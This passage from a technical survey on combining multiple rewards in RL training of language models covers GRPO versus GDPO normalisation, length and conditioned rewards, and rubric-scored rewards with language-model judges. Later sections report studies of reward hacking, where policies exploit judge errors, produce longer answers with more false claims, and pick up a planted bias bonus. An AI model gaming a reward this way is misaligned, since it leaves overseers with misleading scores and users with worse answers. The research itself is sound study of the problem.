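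Liu and colleagues also count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than GRPO. A higher count isn't necessarily better, since random noise would raise it too. One of their examples is mistaken. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. But each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so the normalised values cancel exactly. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals are equal.

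### What a weight is worth within a group

With weights w₁ and w₂, GRPO's advantage is

(w₁(r₁ − m₁) + w₂(r₂ − m₂)) / s

where m₁ and m₂ are the group's average rewards and s is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the separate rewards, and let z₁ and z₂ be the rewards after separate normalisation. Since r₁ − m₁ equals s₁z₁, the advantage is also

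(w₁s₁/s) × z₁ + (w₂s₂/s) × z₂

A reward's effective influence is therefore its weight times its spread within the group, divided by the spread of the total reward. GDPO replaces these factors with the weights themselves, w₁ and w₂.

A model might produce 16 answers to a hard mathematics problem, of which one is correct but too long, eight are short but wrong, and seven are long and wrong. The spread is 0.25 for correctness, 0.52 for length and 0.51 for the total. With equal weights, length therefore has about twice the effective influence of correctness (1.01 against 0.49). The correct answer and the eight short wrong ones all have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each of them the same advantage, 0.85. GDPO gives the correct answer 2.78 and the short wrong ones 0.72, before rescaling across the batch.

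A reward's influence changes from prompt to prompt and during training. If every answer in a group is short enough, length has no spread and its weight has no effect. If every answer is wrong, correctness has no spread, so s equals w₂s₂ and the influence of length is 1, whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. Multiplying all the weights by the same number also has no effect, although it would raise the total pressure in the formula for the optimal policy.

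*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in language-model agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Normalisation cancelled the coefficient meant to keep this reward small, and the agents' steps received advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative.

Learned scores can differ in spread too. In the earlier example, answer E beats D by 2.20 points on politeness, and D beats E by 0.62 on helpfulness. GRPO gives E the positive advantage. GDPO rescales both gaps to the same size, so they cancel.

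*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of normalising rewards before adding them, rather than after, in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One reward measured the model's certainty in its own answers, and the other included a format check. Both versions used the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds, and the typical size of the advantages was also the same. Accuracy reached a peak and stayed there when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were added first.

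### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call external tools, such as a weather service. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the right call. The training set had 4,000 examples, and each run took 100 steps with four answers per prompt. The results are scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged over five runs.

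| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on every measure, although its advantage was small compared with the gain from training at all. More surprisingly, the model never learned the format when trained with the version of GRPO that omits the division. Some developers drop this step because it changes how much easy and hard questions count, and dropping it does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. A likely reason for the failure is that the correctness reward has a wider range. When the answers in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales their differences in format up to full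 size. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the differences in correctness from other groups.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a later study using the same task and rewards, found that under GRPO the correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) describes the opposite order in image classification, where format and accuracy both scored 0 or 1. There, the format reward levelled off early and diluted the accuracy reward. So which reward a policy learns first may depend on the rewards' ranges as well as their difficulty. In the same month as Liu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also proposed normalising each reward separately. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025),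 reweights rewards by their variance, also to stop GRPO from optimising one at the expense of the others.

### Mathematics with a length limit

In the mathematics experiments, a model received one reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another of 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training data contained 40,000 competition-level problems, and each run took 500 steps. They tested the models on five sets of problems. Both training and testing used 16 answers per problem. Test answers could run to 32,000 tokens, so exceeding the 4,000-token limit did not count as an error.

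The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test.

| Model and method | MATH | AIME | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, untrained | 84.3 | 29.8 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, GRPO | 83.6 | 23.1 | 64.5 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, GDPO | 86.2 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, untrained | 93.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 58.2 |
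| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GRPO | 94.1 | 50.2 | 83.8 | 53.2 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GDPO | 93.9 | 53.1 | 84.0 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 94.6 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 93.9 | 54.6 | 85.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, GDPO | 93.9 | 56.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 | 67.5 |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons. GRPO was more accurate in four: MATH and Olympiad with the 7-billion-parameter model, and AMC and Minerva with Qwen3. They tied in the remaining one. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen.

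Training with either method lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Qwen3 fell from 63.7 percent to 56.9 with GDPO and to 54.6 with GRPO. Before this training, 71 to 92 percent of the models' AIME answers exceeded 4,000 tokens, so the length limit probably removed necessary reasoning. The test has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference between methods amounts to about one problem. Liu and colleagues report five runs for tool calling but no repeated runs for mathematics.

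The training curves for the smallest model show how optimising for length held back correctness. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, faster under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO, and the longest answers in each batch became much longer, even though the average length reward stayed near its maximum. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

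The formula for effective influence suggests why GDPO controlled length better. When only one answer in 16 is too long, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, and GRPO gives it little influence if correctness varies more. GDPO normalises the length reward separately, so the long answer still receives −3.75 for length.

### Why halving the weight changed so little

To address the loss of accuracy, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Halving the length weight raised the share of over-long AIME answers only from 2.1 to 2.3 percent under GRPO, and from 0.2 to 0.8 percent under GDPO. They explain that a policy often maximises the easier reward, whatever that reward's weight.

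A small calculation shows how large a change in weight would be needed. Suppose that the policy solves a problem with probability p if it keeps its answer short and q if it writes a long one. With a weight of w on length, a short answer earns p + w on average and a long one earns q. Writing at length pays only if

q − p > w

At w = 1, extra length cannot raise the chance of success enough to outweigh the lost length reward. At w = 0.5, it must raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, which few problems allow, and at w = 0.25 by more than 25 points. This calculation ignores the rescaling in GRPO and GDPO, but it fits the results on AIME, where over-long answers became clearly more common only at w = 0.25. The penalty for drift was very small, so little else kept the policy from shortening its answers.

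### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

The alternative is to condition the easy reward on the hard one, so that an answer gets the length reward only if it is short enough and correct. Llama 2's gate also made one score depend on another, but it replaced the helpfulness score instead of withholding a bonus.

With a conditioned reward, a short answer earns (1 + w)p on average, because a wrong one earns nothing, and a long answer earns q. Writing at length now pays if

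q > (1 + w)p

At w = 1, the extra length must therefore more than double the chance of success. If the policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time with a short answer and 45 percent with a long one, the plain reward averages 1.20 for the short answer and 0.45 for the long one. The conditioned reward averages 0.40 and 0.45. On an easy problem with p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the short answer still gets the higher conditioned reward, which encourages the policy to keep long answers for hard problems.

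The next table shows AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens. The untrained model scored 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of its answers exceeded 4,000 tokens.

| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
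| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's, while over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. This accuracy gain was larger than the one from replacing GRPO with GDPO under the plain reward. Each reduction in the weight now led to more long answers, as intended. However, most of GDPO's change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and AIME accuracy never rose above its level at a weight of 1.

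GRPO could reach about the same accuracy as GDPO if the developer tuned the weight, but with longer answers. Across all five tests, GRPO with a conditioned weight of 0.25 averaged 70.6 percent accuracy, and 20.2 percent of its answers were over-long. GDPO with a weight of 1 averaged 70.4 percent accuracy, and 4.9 percent of its answers were over-long.

Conditioning is simple here because an answer is either correct or not. If a learned score were the hard reward, the developer would have to choose a threshold, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no zero point that means the same thing for every prompt.

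Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with one reward for the share of test cases passed and a length reward that applied only when every test passed. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. They added a third reward for code that ran without errors, which cut GDPO's error rate on one benchmark, CodeContests, from 13.2 to 2.5 percent. But GDPO's pass rates fell on all four benchmarks, most of all on TACO, from 48.4 to 45.1 percent, and its lead over GRPO in pass rate almost disappeared. This may be partly because GDPO with equal weights gives every reward that varies an equal share of the advantage, so each added reward leaves a smaller share for the main one.

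### What separate normalisation magnifies

If one answer in 16 is correct, GDPO gives it an advantage of 3.75 for correctness and each of the others −0.25. The large advantage is useful when the success is real, because a hard problem offers few chances to learn. If the answer was a lucky guess, or the checking rule wrongly accepted it, training reinforces a worthless response just as strongly.

Separate normalisation can also magnify tiny differences between learned scores. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer the last to the first just under 51 percent of the time. Normalising them separately turns the scores into −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, the same values that scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give. If GRPO added the raw scores to a correctness reward that varied within the group, these small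 differences would hardly matter. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test this case, because most of their rewards were 0 or 1 and couldn't differ by a hundredth.

GRPO with a single reward has the same weakness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within the group, so halving their standard deviation quadruples this minimum error. With GDPO, this problem can arise separately for each reward, so a reward with almost no real differences can add noise even when another reward in the group is informative.

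He and colleagues illustrate this with four answers. One reward has nearly converged and varies only by random noise of 0.05 either way, while the other separates a single good answer from the rest. After each reward is normalised separately, the noise adds or subtracts up to 1.41, and the good answer scores 1.73 on the other reward. If the noise favours a different answer, that answer can have the highest total.

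*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) documents GDPO as a setting in the TRL training library. It also describes GOPO, which discards the size of the scores and keeps only their order, on the argument that reward models learn from comparisons and so only the order is trustworthy. However, ranking also spreads nearly equal scores across the full scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead computes each reward's mean and standard deviation on a reference set and then keeps them fixed. Nearly equal scores then stay close together, and rubric marks of 0 or 1 can still share a scale with a reward model's scores.

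### Weights that follow the stage of training

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), by He and colleagues, changes the weights at every step. It computes each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its average, over the whole batch. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. For a 0-or-1 reward, the coefficient is about 3.9 when one answer in 16 succeeds, 1 when half succeed and 0.26 when 15 in 16 do. SAW therefore shifts weight from rewards that the policy has mastered to rewards it seldom earns. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reduces the weight of mastered rewards, and its method reduces to GDPO when this adjustment is switched off.

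SAW works with either GRPO or GDPO. It added less than 3 percent to the time per training step, while a method that compares the gradients of the rewards added 159 to 189 percent.

A drawback is that the coefficient depends on where a reward's zero lies. If scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, adding 9 to every score cuts the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05, although the differences between scores stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters most for learned scores because their zero is arbitrary. Reducing the weight of a mastered reward could also be a mistake for safety, where the rare remaining failures may matter most.

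### Dividing by correlations instead of spreads

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the sum of the rewards and change only the number that GRPO divides by. With the weights included in the rewards, GRPO's divisor is

√(s₁² + s₂² + 2s₁s₂ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards within the group. A reward with a large spread dominates this number. CorrGRPO replaces it with

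√(1 + 1 + 2ρ)

so each reward that varies counts equally in the divisor. When two rewards are identical, ρ is 1 and the divisor is 2, so adding a duplicate reward doesn't double the advantage.

The change multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, it changes the size of each group's update but not its direction. In the example with 16 answers, the correct long answer and the short wrong ones therefore still receive equal advantages. But CorrGRPO prevents a tiny weight from being cancelled. If every answer is wrong and length has a weight of 0.01, GRPO scales the length differences up to full size, while CorrGRPO divides them by 1 and leaves them small. Small differences in a learned score stay small for the same reason.

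The table compares the methods on those 16 answers, starting from equal weights. GDPO's figures are from before it rescales the batch, and SAW's are calculated as if the rest of the batch looked like this group.

| Method | Correct, long (1 answer) | Wrong, short (8) | Wrong, long (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.85 | 0.85 | −1.10 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.46 |
| GDPO | 2.78 | 0.72 | −1.22 |
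| GRPO with SAW | 3.22 | 0.27 | −0.76 |
| GRPO with a conditioned length reward | 3.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Only conditioning makes training discourage the short wrong answers.

### Independent tests of GDPO

Three groups outside NVIDIA have compared GDPO with GRPO. Hu and colleagues used programming problems, and He and colleagues used tool calling and summaries of Reddit posts. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models to describe images. The last column of the table gives the result of each group's own method, which is CorrGRPO for Hu and colleagues and GDPO with SAW for He and colleagues. The cell for Ye and colleagues is empty because they used GDPO itself.

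| Task and model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 31.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Tool calling, 3B | 34.6 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| Summaries (out of 20), 1.5B | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Code, 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| Code, 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Code, 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Code, 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
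| Image descriptions (DCScore), 3B | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 | – |

On tool calling, GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model and lower with the larger one, whereas it led consistently in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different versions of the leaderboard, and the differences here are around a point. On code, the two methods were nearly equal except at 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues and He and colleagues were both promoting alternatives to GDPO, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

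CorrGRPO's largest gain on the coding tests was on LeetCode problems like those it was trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1 percent of 228 test problems, compared with 15.8 percent for GRPO and 16.2 percent for GDPO. But only 80.7 percent of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5 percent for GRPO. Applying the correlation idea to GDPO's final rescaling did not improve results, as the average across the four coding tests was 48.2 percent instead of 48.9. CorrGRPO doesn't change the direction of any group's update, so its gains must come from how strongly different prompts count or from the overall size of the updates.

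The image-description results are the strongest independent evidence for GDPO. The three rewards were continuous scores for accuracy, coverage and language, all based on a language model's judgments, so they resemble learned rewards more closely than Liu and colleagues' rules do. With equal weights, GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising them, left the model worse than before training on all three tests, while GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, improved it on all three. Ye and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the sum. The GRPO model also wrote shorter descriptions than the untrained one, so it may have learned to avoid errors by describing less.

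He and colleagues also used a language model to judge summaries, and GDPO scored 0.6 points out of 20 higher than GRPO. But the same judge scored the summaries in training and in the final test, so the result can't show whether GDPO makes a policy more likely to exploit the judge's errors.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, is less favourable to GDPO. It lists four variants, none of which beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one number and gated the extra ones behind correctness. According to the diagnosis in the logs, the plain version, with five rewards, failed because the correctness signal became diluted. These are brief notes on individual runs, and one of the four ran out of memory. Still, the advice that follows from them, to give the auxiliary rewards only for correct answers, agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for conditioned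 rewards.

Separate normalisation also does not resolve conflicts between aims. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, because it merges the rewards into a single advantage before each update. When an answer is better on one aim and worse on another, the two normalised rewards push the update in opposite directions, and the weights determine which has the greater effect.

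## Rubrics: many criteria scored by a language model

A rule can be used to check a final answer or count tokens, but it can't be used to assess whether medical advice is sound. For such open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model, called the judge, score each answer against it. Each criterion acts as a small reward, so the developer again has to combine several rewards, and the criteria often differ from prompt to prompt. Rubrics can also supplement rule-based rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answer is correct.

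### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built two datasets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. It wrote 7.5 on average, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

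One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion is that the answer explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

During training, the policy, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward for GRPO. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

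sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

### When minor criteria outvote the essential one

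Suppose someone asks about a sudden, very severe headache. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling them to seek emergency care and 3 to explaining the possible causes. Asking about other symptoms, describing what a hospital would do, and using plain language each have a weight of 1.

An answer that only tells the person to go to hospital at once scores 5/11, or 0.45. An answer that meets every other criterion but never mentions emergency care scores 6/11, or 0.55. If a GRPO group contains just these two answers, the dangerous one gets an advantage of 0.71 and the safe one −0.71.

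Under Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing medical rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum can enforce this only if the essential criterion weighs more than all the others combined, which here means more than 6. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the two answers would score 0.38 and 0.62, which is even further apart.

The developer could instead make the other criteria count only when the answer meets the essential one, like a length reward that applies only to correct answers. The dangerous answer would then score zero. But if no answer in a group met the essential criterion, all would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from that group. An overall mark avoids both problems if the judge penalises the omission heavily but still gives bad answers different marks. The developer then relies on the judge to weigh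 the criteria sensibly and can't inspect the weights it effectively used.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, its relative advantage was up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

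In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
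| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric did almost as well as a judge given a rubric written without the reference answer.

In another comparison, the importance labels made little difference. The score was 37.2 percent with the full rubrics and 38.8 percent without the labels. It fell to 34.9 percent when only the essential criteria were kept, so the policy learned something from the less important criteria too.

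GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench scores may include errors that the policy had learned to exploit. The advantage was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is a more independent check because its questions have known answers.

### How the developer questions the judge

Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. In the headache rubric, an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores the same as one that meets the causes criterion and any two minor ones. GRPO can't learn from the difference between tied answers.

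Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with marks from 0 to 10 for each criterion in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies with two judges and scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. The finer marks led to a higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the larger training judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet on medical questions, this judge's finer marks were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts, as measured by agreement with a majority of three stronger models, although they left fewer ties.

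Policies did best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. The advantage was largest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead to a mistaken verdict. Many of the differences in both experiments were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Errors among the best answers

Ties between good answers do more harm than ties between bad ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the formula for the optimal policy. Under strong optimisation, this policy gives nearly all the probability to the answers with the highest proxy rewards.

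They assume that the true quality of the reference policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward has the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the optimised policy's average quality is

∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy reward u. The table applies this formula to a correct proxy, to one that ranks the worse half of the answers backwards, and to one that ranks the better half backwards. The reference policy's average quality is 0.50.

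| KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Worse half backwards | Better half backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Errors in scoring the worse half of answers soon stop mattering, but errors in the better half cause over-optimisation, where true quality rises and then falls. The analysis assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal proxy rewards, so it leaves out some real errors, such as a judge wildly overrating one particular bad answer, as in the theory of heavy-tailed errors.

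To distinguish the best answers, a developer needs examples of them, but the reference policy rarely writes any. Answers from stronger models are easier to get, but an ordinary reward model trained on them may learn to reward those models' superficial habits. A rubric can avoid this because it rewards only what its criteria describe.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use strong answers to refine the rubric. They score a pool of answers with the current rubric, ask a language model to add or sharpen criteria that separate the top two, and repeat. For one medical question, two good answers tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

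The policy in the experiments was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row used great answers from a wider range of models.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
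|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

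The refined rubrics still made many errors when comparing good answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the last version agreed with GPT-4.1 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent for the initial rubrics. Ties counted as errors, so these figures shouldn't be compared with random choice. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement was 69.8 percent.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini marked the training answers. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the rubric and the final judge would reflect the same preferences, but it can't reveal errors that the models share. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

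### Over-optimisation under independent judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies with judges that were not used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

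Every 25 training steps, the study took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

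Both judges made the same three kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, inferred a point the answer had not made, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific claim. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the mistakes, and the proportions barely changed during training.

Using a better judge didn't fix problems with the rubrics. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when it compared answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

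About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent depended on checking whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Longer answers can collect more of these rewards, and the policy's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics.

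They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let the policy write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, improvement on this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the score's peak. But it can't detect what a rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained policy.

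### Changing the rubric at every step

A policy can learn a trick that satisfies one criterion and reuse it on every prompt with a similar criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

Omitting criteria at random during training only rescales an answer's average lead over its group, but it makes leads that rest on few criteria less reliable. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If training omits each criterion half the time, independently of the others, the variance is 6.25 for the first lead and 1.25 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this calculation as an intuition, not as an established explanation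 of their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge, on test prompts from different datasets. With the full medical rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores but not why they moved in opposite directions.

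The next table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy with and without dropping about half the criteria.

| Task | Peak, full rubric | Peak, dropout | Average over steps 400–600, full rubric | Average over steps 400–600, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science, training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires the gold judge, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The gold judge also used rubrics, so its scores may not reflect the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

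In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain superficial feature. They tracked the original rubric score separately. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, starting earlier when the feature was more common in good answers early in training. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the most damaging bias lowered it to 36.1.

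Most of these checks replace one language model with another. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their panel with human experts on individual criteria and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as well as people agreed with each other, but they acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the training judges. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also used language models as judges in both training and testing, compared its test judge with three human raters on 150 answers. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average of two raters, about the same as the third rater's correlation with that average. But the raters were the paper's authors, and the judge tended to rate some kinds of answers as less harmful than they did.

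### Weighting safety rules by entropy

If hand-set weights are unreliable, developers can try to derive them from data. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. The answers came from about 70,000 human comparisons. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

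Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

exp(−H/τ)

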